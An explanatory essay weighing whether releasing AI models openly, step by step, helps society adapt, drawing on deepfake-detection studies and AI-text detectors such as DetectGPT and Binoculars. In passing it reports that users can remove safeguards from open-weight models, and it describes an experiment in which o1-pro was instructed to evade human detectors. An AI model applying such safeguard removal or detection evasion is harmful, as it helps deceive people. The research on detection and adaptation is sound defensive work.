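# Does releasing AI models openly, step by step, help society adapt?

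## The claim and where it came from

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it for their own purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that such a release is irreversible and that users can remove safeguards more easily from open models than from closed ones. It also states that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

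The main alternative to open release is a hosted product, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. The developer can monitor and limit what users ask for, or cut them off. Either way, the capability spreads from the firm that first built it to many users, which researchers call diffusion, but with open weights nobody controls how far it spreads.

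Since at least 2021 some developers have argued that open release, repeated at each level of capability, makes society safer. The public, companies and governments get to know a weaker system before a stronger one arrives, so the reasoning goes, and no laboratory can spring years of hidden progress on them at once. This is a claim about causes, and it has five links:

1. A developer releases a capability openly.
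2. People and institutions meet it.
3. They learn from it, or build defences against its misuse.
4. The defences are in place before the next level of capability arrives.
5. The defences still work at that level.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a developer publishes a model that writes fluent phishing messages, the fraudulent emails that trick people into handing over a password. Criminals may download it within a day, while the payroll clerks they target never hear of it. Or the clerks may see hundreds of machine-written emails and conclude only that spam has got worse. Perhaps their employer draws the right lesson and orders new log-in hardware, but it arrives after the next model is released. Or the defence is ready on time, but it is a training course on spotting awkward phrasing, and criminals use the next model to phone the clerk in her manager's voice. The first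 link can also fail if developers publish nothing for several years and then release something far stronger, because nobody has had a weaker system to practise on.

Each link depends on the earlier ones, so moderate confidence in each gives rather low confidence in the whole chain. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones have held, should give the chain about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Adaptation comes in degrees, so this calculation is a caution rather than an estimate.

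The claim is also comparative, though its supporters do not always say so. For it to hold, people must adapt better or sooner after an open release than they would have if the same capability had reached them as a hosted product, or if they had only read about it. The gain must also outweigh the harm that people do with the downloaded copies in the meantime.

### What counts as adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They follow an AI harm through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, or phishing tailored to a particular person or firm. A developer builds a general-purpose model, the model reaches the public, and a criminal uses it to mass-produce tailored messages to the staff of, say, an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs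 when one of the messages gets the criminal into the company's files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or finds its weak points.

Measures at the first two stages change what developers build, such as by training a model to refuse certain requests, or who can have it, such as by offering it only through an API. Adaptation covers all the later stages. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected negative impacts from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They compare it with climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from coping with the warming that happens anyway.

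They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, the company hides its staff's names and contact details, and the state credibly threatens phishers with punishment. Defence is meant to make the messages fail once they are sent, through staff training, software that flags suspicious mail, and a rule that very few employees can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm after a successful break-in. The company might have planted misleading documents among the real ones, or the government might make it less tempting for engineers with unwritten know-how to work for the buyer.

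Resilience here means the capacity to keep adapting as new risks appear. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: identify, forecast and assess the risks; identify and assess possible responses; then implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work. In the phishing case, that might mean noticing that a new model can write in a named colleague's style, weighing a better mail filter against tighter access to files, and then counting how many employees still click. The cycle then starts again, because the next model may write differently or pose a risk that doesn't involve writing. Knowing about a risk does not guarantee that society will act on it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood.

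This framework partly supports open release, because some information about how people use a system, and what goes wrong, appears only after deployment, and early information gives everyone longer to respond. But the decision to release a model is part of diffusion, which the definition of adaptation holds fixed. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, meaning gradually widening access, because it slows diffusion and so gives society more time. They also connect openness and adaptation in the opposite direction from the five-link claim, arguing that a society that has adapted well can enjoy the benefits of open models with less of the harm. Their example of early preparation did not depend on an open release. Before AI tools that find software flaws had spread, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against them.

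So the framework leaves the central question open. Adaptation may follow from release, or it may have to come first.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing a language model

An early written version of the argument came from EleutherAI, a group of online volunteers who set out to build a language model like OpenAI's GPT-3 and give it away. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but had not released its weights. In a 2021 essay, the volunteers gave three reasons for releasing their own model's weights.

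EleutherAI's first argument was about safety research. Some of that research, especially the study of what goes on inside a model, requires the weights, and researchers without a large budget had no way to get the weights of a model as large as GPT-3. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous". People therefore had time to study large models before such models became a serious threat. The argument depends on the fifth link, which was uncertain. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of the same architecture, in which case lessons from a GPT-3-sized model would carry over. In the same passage, it observed that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, which is a reason to study large models but also a reason to doubt that any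 given model is large enough to teach what matters.

EleutherAI also argued that secrecy had already failed. It estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 occurred when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that such a model was possible and fairly simple to build. Well-funded groups were already building similar models, and EleutherAI named several, including Megatron-LM, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and assumed they would get the technology regardless.

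EleutherAI offered no measurements for either figure. The argument is fairly persuasive for governments and large companies, which can afford to train a model, but weaker for phishers, who typically cannot train a large model but can download one. The argument concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. If it succeeds, it shows that publishing does little damage, but not that publishing helps anyone adapt.

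EleutherAI also argued that holding language models back would leave society's underlying weakness in place. It described the models as only the latest tool for attacking a society's shared sense of what is true, alongside troll farms and recommendation algorithms. "Security through obscurity is not security," it wrote, so people had to study the attacks and develop countermeasures. It called language models a kind of "Photoshop for text" and said that nobody had responded to Photoshop by banning it or restricting research on image manipulation.

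EleutherAI also said in the essay that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might be capable of. (GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the hypothetical model is more than 5,000 times larger.) EleutherAI was therefore defending open release only where somebody else had already run a comparable system for a year without disaster, not at the frontier. It said almost nothing about whether the countermeasures would be ready before the next model.

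### Stability AI and Stable Diffusion

The argument reached a much larger public in August 2022, when Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from a text prompt and runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The company gave the weights to researchers first and to everyone a few weeks later. At the time of the first release, more than 10,000 testers were producing 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which gave "democratizing image generation" as an aim. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the licence that came with the weights, which made users responsible for ethical and lawful use, and a filter for unwanted images that users could adjust.

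Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, made the plainest statement about society adjusting in an interview with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose column ran in the Taipei Times (2022). Olson had used the company's model, Stable Diffusion, to fake pictures of Boris Johnson and of the Palace of Westminster on fire. Mostaque replied that fake images were on the rise whatever his company did, and that people would get used to the idea that "anyone can create that image on their phone, in one second". They would assume that somebody had generated any shocking picture they saw. When Olson remarked on the irony of the company's name, he told her that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway".

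This prediction concerns the second and third links, and it lacks detail. Mostaque expected people to become generally suspicious of pictures, but he did not describe how anyone would tell a false picture from a true one. Suspicion can also do harm, as Bernardi and colleagues mention, because public figures can dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. Adaptation was not his main reason for openness. He told Olson that control of such models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". In a November 2022 interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque — Stable Diffusion, Stability AI, and What’s Next*, he spoke of closing the digital divide and of creative tools as a public good.

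In the same interview, Mostaque said that image generation had suddenly gone from about 10 per cent of the way there to 80 and then 90. He had not expected that quality until the following year at the earliest. This fits poorly with the idea of small steps. Open release does not by itself make progress gradual, because if the technology improves suddenly, an open release passes that sudden improvement on to everybody.

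By May 2023 Stability AI was describing a more definite defence. In its statement to a US House subcommittee, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), it described attaching authenticity data to images so that users and platforms could recognise AI-assisted content. It was building this into its hosted applications, where it controlled the software that produced the images. Someone running the downloaded model on their own machine could leave the data out.

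### OpenAI's iterative deployment

The best-known form of the claim comes from OpenAI, which has kept most of its model weights private. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successively stronger systems to the public so that developers and society can learn from each one. In 2023 OpenAI applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," it wrote, because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. It also wanted to avoid the world having only one chance to get things right. In 2025, OpenAI repeated in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the purpose was partly to "give society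 time to adapt". It tied the policy to its belief that AGI would arrive through a continuous series of systems, which others in the field dispute.

Open weights were a small part of this. The 2023 statement mentioned open-sourcing only once, in a parenthesis that also mentioned the API. OpenAI had published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 after a staged release, and later published the weights of specialised models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it released its flagship models from GPT-3 onward through the API and ChatGPT.

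The difference matters because, in iterative deployment as OpenAI practised it, the public learned what the models could do while OpenAI learned how people used them and changed the product accordingly. For example, OpenAI (2024) told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and OpenAI would never have seen them. With an open release, the public still learns what the model can do, and outside researchers can also examine its internals. But the developer largely loses the ability to learn from how people use the model, and to withdraw it. A good record for hosted products is therefore weak evidence about open weights.

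When the NTIA asked for views on powerful models with widely available weights, OpenAI extended iterative deployment to them in its comment. It claimed to have seen the benefits "across both product releases and weight releases". As evidence, it offered its own experience, chiefly that it had noticed no significant misuse of GPT-2, and it cited no measurement of anyone adapting. Commercial interest may also have shaped both companies' views. OpenAI sold hosted access and acknowledged in the comment that revenue was one motive for its API, while Stability AI planned to earn money from services built around open models.

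OpenAI attached the condition that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risk before any release, open or hosted. Tests of open-weight models should include modified versions that a malicious user could plausibly make, for example by further training. Because such a user can remove the safeguards, OpenAI reasoned that if a future model posed severe risks, making an open release safer might depend on strengthening society's defences. Operators of critical infrastructure could get early access to improve their security, and companies that synthesise DNA could screen orders more carefully. The developer could warn the people most exposed, or keep the model behind an API for a while, "to create both time and motivation" for such work. OpenAI compared this with security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until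 the maker has had time to fix it.

That reverses the order of the five links for dangerous models. People first learn of the capability through a warning or limited access, then build their defences, and the open release comes afterwards, if it comes at all. OpenAI's 2025 statement went a little further, saying that the company might give some future systems only to trusted users, or release tools made by an AI instead of the AI itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, proposes similar tiers, allowing open access where it is safe and deferring it otherwise. It also calls for the public to be prepared as well as shielded, whereas Mostaque had expected that preparation to follow from the release.

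## What people learn from contact with synthetic media

Emad Mostaque predicted that people would get used to generated pictures, but he did not say what they would then be able to do. They might learn to tell a synthetic picture, voice or text from a real one. They might also become harder to deceive, which does not always require spotting the fake. A payroll clerk who cannot tell that her manager's voice is cloned is still safe if she always calls him back before moving money. People would also need to keep trusting real material that deserves it, because someone who believes nothing will avoid being fooled by fakes but will ignore a genuine warning from her bank.

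Psychologists separate skill from mere suspicion with two numbers. Suppose two people each listen to 100 recordings, half of them fake, and each flags 40 of the 50 fakes. The first also flags 10 of the real recordings, and the second flags 40 of them. Both have caught 80 per cent of the fakes, but only the first can tell the difference. Sensitivity, written d′, measures this:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of fakes a person flags, F is the share of real items she flags by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. The first listener scores about 1.7 and the second scores zero. The other number, the criterion, measures how readily someone answers "fake", rightly or wrongly.

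### How people do without help

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent, and the margin of error included 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. People did slightly better with voices (62 per cent) and video (57) than with images (53) and text (52), though the margins of error for each medium were wide.

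The last search for papers was in October 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion came out. People could have learned from those two years of contact and still scored no better, because generators improved over the same period. But someone who receives a fake has to deal with the current generator, and an average person's eye or ear offered little protection against it.

A newer analysis of still pictures of faces had a similar result. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found 56.1 per cent accuracy, which was reliably above chance. People judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Stockner and colleagues warn against reading much practical value into the accuracy figure.

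People can do worse than chance at telling real faces from those made by a recent generator. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people 80 photographs of real faces and 80 faces made with StyleGAN3, one at a time. Two groups of about 60 people with ordinary face-recognition ability spotted 31 and 30 per cent of the fakes. Their sensitivity was below zero, meaning that they flagged real faces as fake more often than synthetic ones. Psychologists call this hyperrealism. It may arise because generated faces tend towards the average, and average faces look familiar. Participants in earlier studies did better against StyleGAN2, the previous version, and Gray and colleagues think the improved generator probably explains the difference.

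In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs and asked 300 listeners to label single clips, most of them a few seconds long, as real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly labelled 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. Earlier experiments, which used weaker cloning tools and fewer speakers, had reported accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) likewise found that listeners leaned towards calling voice clones human.

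Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, list familiarity with the person shown among the things that affect how well people detect deepfakes. But a 2025 experiment with OpenAI's image generator reached the conclusion in its title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. The researchers showed the faces at a reasonable size and barred people from taking part on a phone, where details are harder to inspect.

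### People who work with chatbots every day

The best evidence that people can learn to detect synthetic media through contact with it comes from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle.

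Four readers who never used chatbots, or did not use them for writing, flagged 57 per cent of the machine-written articles as machine-written, along with 52 per cent of the human-written ones. They were practically guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who regularly used chatbots for writing work flagged 93 per cent of the machine-written articles and about 3 per cent of the human-written ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. Over five rounds and 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

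The experienced readers had learned to recognise AI's overused words, such as "testament" and "crucial", its lists that always had three items, and its quotations that all sounded like the same speaker. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Much of this skill carried over to other models. Three of the four readers who had never used Anthropic's Claude still caught at least 96.7 per cent of its articles. Partway through the study, OpenAI released o1-pro, a kind of model none of the five readers had encountered, and four of them caught 90 per cent or more of its articles. Russell and colleagues then instructed o1-pro to avoid the clues the readers had listed. The readers' majority vote was still correct for every article in that round.

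But two of the five readers were misled by cues they had learned. One, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had used only ChatGPT, flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude round. Another, a copy-editor who used ChatGPT daily, had caught 93 to 100 per cent of the machine-written articles in the second and third rounds, but treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The model o1-pro used both, so the copy-editor's score fell to 17 per cent and then, once the model had its instructions, to zero. Anyone relying on that reader would have been left with little or no protection after a single model release, and would have had no warning.

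The way Russell and colleagues found these readers limits what the result can show about exposure. One of the five came from a pilot. To find the others, the researchers recruited ten frequent users with backgrounds in editing or writing and tested them on five articles that most of the pilot readers had got wrong. Those who judged at least four correctly went on to the full first round, where they needed 90 per cent. Four of the ten passed both stages. This selection ensured high first-round scores. The four later rounds are a fair test of these five readers, but they don't show how many frequent users are equally good. Russell and colleagues say they were looking for the upper limit of human performance.

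The study also does not separate the effect of chatbot use from that of professional skill with prose. People who edit for a living might both use chatbots more and notice odd phrasing more easily. One of the four participants who were poor at detecting AI text worked in finance or operations and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day, though not for writing. This is only one person, but it suggests that frequent use is not enough unless people pay close attention to the output.

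### What a few minutes of teaching can do

Experiments that assign people to training avoid self-selection. Gray and colleagues gave new participants about five minutes of instruction before the same faces test. They pointed out typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that joined the face strangely, and then gave participants ten practice faces with feedback. Ordinary participants then spotted 51 per cent of the fakes, compared with 31 per cent in the untrained group. But they flagged real faces about as often as fake ones, so they were still no better than guessing at telling the two apart. The training did remove the tendency to judge fakes as real more often than photographs.

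It did more for super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. Their score rose from 41 to 64 per cent, with sensitivity clearly above chance. That could help a police force or a bank that checks identity documents, but it does little for the general public.

The training also depended on visible flaws. Gray and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on passport photographs that blend two people's faces. Training helped in one, where the blended photographs had blurred hair and jawlines, but not in the other, where different researchers had removed those flaws and taught subtler signs. Gray and colleagues expect training to help less as generators leave fewer flaws. They did not retest anyone later, but they cite another experiment in which the benefit of training lasted at least 20 days.

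Teaching people what to look for differs from ordinary contact. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing contact alone in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. They cloned the voices of three Mandarin speakers with GPT-SoVITS, an open-source voice tool, and had 30 listeners judge 297 sentences as human or AI. The listeners then heard about 12 minutes of stories, each labelled "human" or "AI", with no hints about what to listen for. Afterwards they judged 297 new sentences.

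Average sensitivity to the best clones rose only from 0.27 to 0.34. The improvement across all voices narrowly missed statistical significance with 30 listeners, so a modest benefit remains possible. After the labelled stories, recordings of brain activity did show a new difference between responses to human and synthetic speech. The listeners' hearing had apparently begun to register a difference that they could not yet use. They did clearly become more willing to label any voice as AI, including the human ones.

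Across the wider literature, helping viewers detect synthetic media raises their average accuracy to 65 per cent in Diel and colleagues' analysis and to 62 per cent in Stockner and colleagues' analysis of faces. Part of the gain in Diel and colleagues' analysis comes from software that advises viewers or exaggerates the flaws in a fake, which can raise accuracy without teaching viewers anything. Somoray and colleagues report mixed results from attempts to improve detection.

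### Being harder to deceive

Participants in a detection experiment know that some of the material is fake, but a person who answers the phone at work usually has no such warning. Barrington and colleagues came closer to that situation in a second experiment, which didn't tell listeners that some voices were synthetic. The 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They were good at telling real voices apart, and rarely confused two different speakers even though the researchers had paired similar voices.

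People who think a fake recording is real may still doubt what it says, because they also weigh it against everything else they know. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger on a representative sample of Americans. Deepfake videos persuaded more than 40 per cent of viewers that an invented political scandal had happened. A written headline or an audio recording making the same claim was about as persuasive. If that holds generally, people who became very good at spotting fake video could still be deceived by the same lie in print.

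PsyPost reported on an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Among American participants, watching the clip twice seems to have made the damage slightly worse, though it did not make the clip's claims more believable. Most of the effect had faded within the week.

Some evidence suggests that teaching helps people deal with deepfakes. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and found that media literacy made a difference to how deepfakes affected credibility and people's willingness to share them. A researcher who ran another experiment wrote in The Conway Daily Sun that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes.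 Because somebody designed those lessons, the results are evidence for public education, which a government can pay for whether or not anyone publishes model weights.

The habit that would help the payroll clerk most is checking a request through a second channel, which none of these experiments measures. Checking this way takes no perceptual skill, and it stays useful as generators improve. Contact with synthetic voices might well encourage the habit, since someone who has cloned her own voice in a minute has a good reason to distrust an urgent call. This is probably the most plausible version of Mostaque's prediction, but an experiment that asks people to label clips cannot test it.

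### What suspicion costs

More suspicion is useful only if it falls mostly on fakes, and that depends on how common fakes are. In laboratory tests, half or more of the items are usually synthetic. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 voices someone hears are clones, and that she performs like the average listener in Barrington and colleagues' labelling test. She would flag about 12 of the clones and about 320 of the real voices, so more than 96 per cent of the voices she flagged would be real. The shift that Yang and colleagues observed made some sense in their experiment, where two-thirds of the sentences were synthetic, but in ordinary life it would mostly lead listeners to doubt real people.

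Warnings about deepfakes can be enough to make people doubt genuine videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found this in two survey experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. They had suspected that advice to be critical of political videos might lead voters to distrust all of them.

That kind of suspicion helps people who want to dismiss true evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a public figure gains by doing this, according to an essay from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because such denials become more believable. On this theory, if openly released generators teach people what can be faked, they also make these denials more convincing.

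Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the dividend exists. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving four politicians, usually from written reports but sometimes, in two of the experiments, from video. Some then read an invented response from the politician. One version suggested that nobody could know what was true any more. Another blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally behind the politician.

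Both responses raised support for the politician among voters of different parties when the scandal had appeared in text. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. They largely failed when the scandal had appeared on video, although the appeal to supporters had some success in one experiment. Schiff and colleagues had also expected such claims to damage trust in the media, but generally found that they did not.

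The dividend was largest for text, which people could fabricate long before language models existed. This fits poorly with the simple theory that awareness of deepfakes drives the dividend, since one would then expect it to be largest for video, where deepfakes are the obvious excuse. The experiments also did not vary how much participants knew about AI, so they cannot show whether awareness makes the dividend grow.

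Still, video presumably offers protection because people believe it is hard to fake. If they came to distrust video as readily as Mostaque expected them to distrust pictures, politicians might be able to dismiss it as easily as a written report. Video generators have improved a good deal since Schiff and colleagues published in February 2024.

People can learn to spot synthetic media without coming to distrust genuine media. Russell and colleagues' five readers became very good at spotting machine-written articles, and wrongly flagged only about 6 per cent of human-written ones on average over all five rounds. Trust seems to suffer when people learn that fakes exist but not how to recognise them, which is roughly the effect of a warning, a news story or a few minutes of labelled clips.

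### How much of the learning came from open weights

The people who learned most in these experiments had learned from hosted products. All five of Russell and colleagues' skilled readers used ChatGPT, and only one also listed openly available models. The articles they judged also came from hosted models. ElevenLabs supplied the voice clones for Barrington and colleagues. Its service was also used to make the best-known voice fake in American politics, the call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month, so people didn't need downloadable weights to find out that a voice could be copied.

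Open tools helped the researchers who ran these experiments. Yang and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-SoVITS on recordings of their own speakers, and Gray and colleagues could generate faces with StyleGAN3, whose code is public. Members of the public would have benefited only indirectly, through better training or advice.

To show that open release teaches the public, researchers would have to compare similar people who encountered the technology in different ways. They could, for example, randomly assign people to use a downloadable generator for a month, use a hosted one, or read about the technology. They would then test how well everyone recognized output from that generator and its successor when it was mixed into mostly genuine material, and repeat the test some months later. None of the experiments here makes that comparison. Their participants either chose their own exposure over years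 or received a few minutes of it in a laboratory.

Openness may also add exposure that teaches people less. Russell and colleagues' readers knew which drafts came from a chatbot because they worked with them, Gray and colleagues gave their participants the right answers, and Yang and colleagues labelled every story. Someone who receives a convincing fake in ordinary life gets no label, and if nothing goes wrong she never learns that she was mistaken. A person who downloads a model and experiments with it may learn a great deal, but people who just see the results can learn from them only if somebody says they are synthetic. With downloaded weights, the user decides whether to tell them.

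## Building detectors from open generators

Software may be able to recognise synthetic pictures and articles even when they are unlabelled. Generators leave statistical traces in their output, and a program can measure traces that people cannot see or hear. The case for open release is more concrete here than it was for public familiarity, because researchers who have a generator's weights can study how it works and use parts of it to build a detector. How strongly this supports the wider argument depends on whether they needed the weights and whether a detector built from one generator still works on the next.

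### What a detector builder gets from the weights

A researcher can train a detector on outputs collected from a hosted product, but she has to accept the provider's settings and file format. If she has the model's weights, she can make as many labelled examples as her hardware allows, and she can choose the prompts, the number of processing steps and whether to compress the files.

If every fake in a detector's training set is compressed and every photograph is uncompressed, the detector can score perfectly just by recognising compression. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) tried to save their generated pictures without compression, but Adobe Firefly's website only offered downloads as JPEGs, which are compressed.

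The weights also give access to the model's inner workings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a detector can use these probabilities to judge how typical a text is of the model. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a small set of numbers and expands it again. The autoencoder leaves a trace in the finished picture. A company could share only the probabilities or the autoencoder, but with open weights, researchers don't have to wait for it to do so.

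### Classifiers trained on samples

The simplest kind of detector is a classifier. Its builder trains it on many pictures labeled real or generated, adjusting it until its answers are mostly right. Such classifiers do well on images from the generators used in training but often fail on images from others. Even a small difference in how two generators process images can cause this failure.

Park and Owens suspected that earlier classifiers had been trained on pictures from too few generators. They wrote a program that downloaded image models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them, and made about 400 pictures with each of 4,763 models. Many of these models were variants of Stable Diffusion. The researchers added pictures from 19 hand-picked models with more varied designs and set aside 21 others for testing, including 11 commercial models such as versions of Midjourney, DALL·E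 and Imagen. In all, they had 2.7 million generated pictures from 4,803 models and a similar number of real ones.

Their best classifier was right 89.2 per cent of the time, on average, for the 21 generators it had never seen. On the same test, an older classifier trained on a single generator scored 51.3 per cent, and another trained on eight scored 81.8. The best classifier's mean average precision was 0.987, where 1 means ranking every fake above every real picture. It was therefore better at ranking pictures than at classifying them as real or fake, probably because one cut-off doesn't suit every generator.

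In a separate experiment, Park and Owens kept the number of training pictures at 100,000 and varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333. Detection improved steadily, even on pictures from generators with quite different designs from those in the training set, then began to level off after about 1,000 generators. Variety of design also mattered. On pictures from commercial models, a classifier trained only on the 19 hand-picked generators did about as well as one trained on the thousands from Hugging Face, with fewer than half as many training pictures. Combining the two sets worked best.

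Open release clearly helped here, since nobody could have sampled thousands of generators through company websites. But it also created much of the need for such varied training data. Park and Owens say the thousands of open models make detection harder, because each variant can leave slightly different traces. They advise against applying classifiers trained on their collection directly to real-world material, because the error rates are still too high for many critical uses and a mistake could mean falsely accusing an artist of faking her work.

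### Scoring text by its probabilities

Text detectors can use a language model to measure how likely each word in a passage is. Text generators mostly pick likely words, because their output soon becomes incoherent otherwise. Human writers choose unlikely words more often.

In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built a tool that colours each word according to its rank among a language model's predictions. A word in the top 10 is green, one in the top 100 yellow, one in the top 1,000 red, and anything else purple. The tool also shows how probable each word was and how uncertain the model was at that point. Human-written text contained words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated text. With the colours, students' accuracy in spotting generated text rose from 54 to 72 per cent.

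GLTR is one of the clearest cases of a weaker open model helping against a stronger one. While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, the tool used the small version (117 million parameters) to analyse text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, whose weights were not yet public. The small model's word ranks separated human from machine-written articles with an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was small, with 50 articles from each of six sources, and one of the three machine sources was a newspaper's automated reporting system, not GPT-2. The small GPT-2 was useful but not essential, since the tool worked almost as well (0.85) with BERT, an open model from a different family.

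DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DetectGPT*, tests whether a particular model wrote a passage. It works in three steps:

1. A second model makes up to 100 slightly reworded copies of the passage.
2. The suspected model calculates the probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's score.

In symbols:

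d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Here x is the passage, x̃ is a reworded copy and p is the probability under the suspected model. If that model wrote the passage, the wording is already likely under the model, and most changes make it less likely. Suppose the original scores −100 and the copies average −112. The difference of 12 suggests that the model wrote the passage. A human-written passage might score −130 and its copies −129, because the writer did not choose words according to the model's probabilities. The detector flags a passage when the difference, adjusted for how much the copies' scores vary, exceeds a chosen threshold.

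DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95 on news articles written by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX and two of the other four models in the main test. It had argued in 2021 that open weights would let people study attacks and develop countermeasures, as researchers did with DetectGPT.

Even so, DetectGPT needs only the probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues also ran it on GPT-3 and a similar-sized commercial model through their APIs, with an average AUC of 0.83. Most APIs provided probabilities at the time, but ChatGPT did not. Detection got worse when the researchers scored text with a different model from the one that wrote it. Later work reduced both difficulties. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) compares alternatives word by word, which avoids scoring every reworded copy. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates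 the missing probabilities so that such methods can be used with closed models.

Another problem is that the detector has no access to the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are predictable given the request, but without it the combination is so improbable that a simple detector classifies the text as human-written.

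Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with two closely related language models. It measures how improbable the text is, then divides by how improbable one model's predictions are to the other on the same text:

B(s) = log PPL₁(s) / log X-PPL₁,₂(s)

log PPL₁(s) = −(1/L) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)

log X-PPL₁,₂(s) = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σ_w p₁,ᵢ(w) log p₂,ᵢ(w)

The text s has L tokens (words or pieces of words), and xᵢ is the token at position i. The functions p₁ and p₂ give the two models' probabilities for the next token, given all the tokens before it, and w runs over every possible next token. PPL is perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A strange topic raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so its effect largely cancels out. The score then mainly reflects how much less predictable the writer's choices were than a language model's would have been. A low score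 indicates that a machine wrote the text. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

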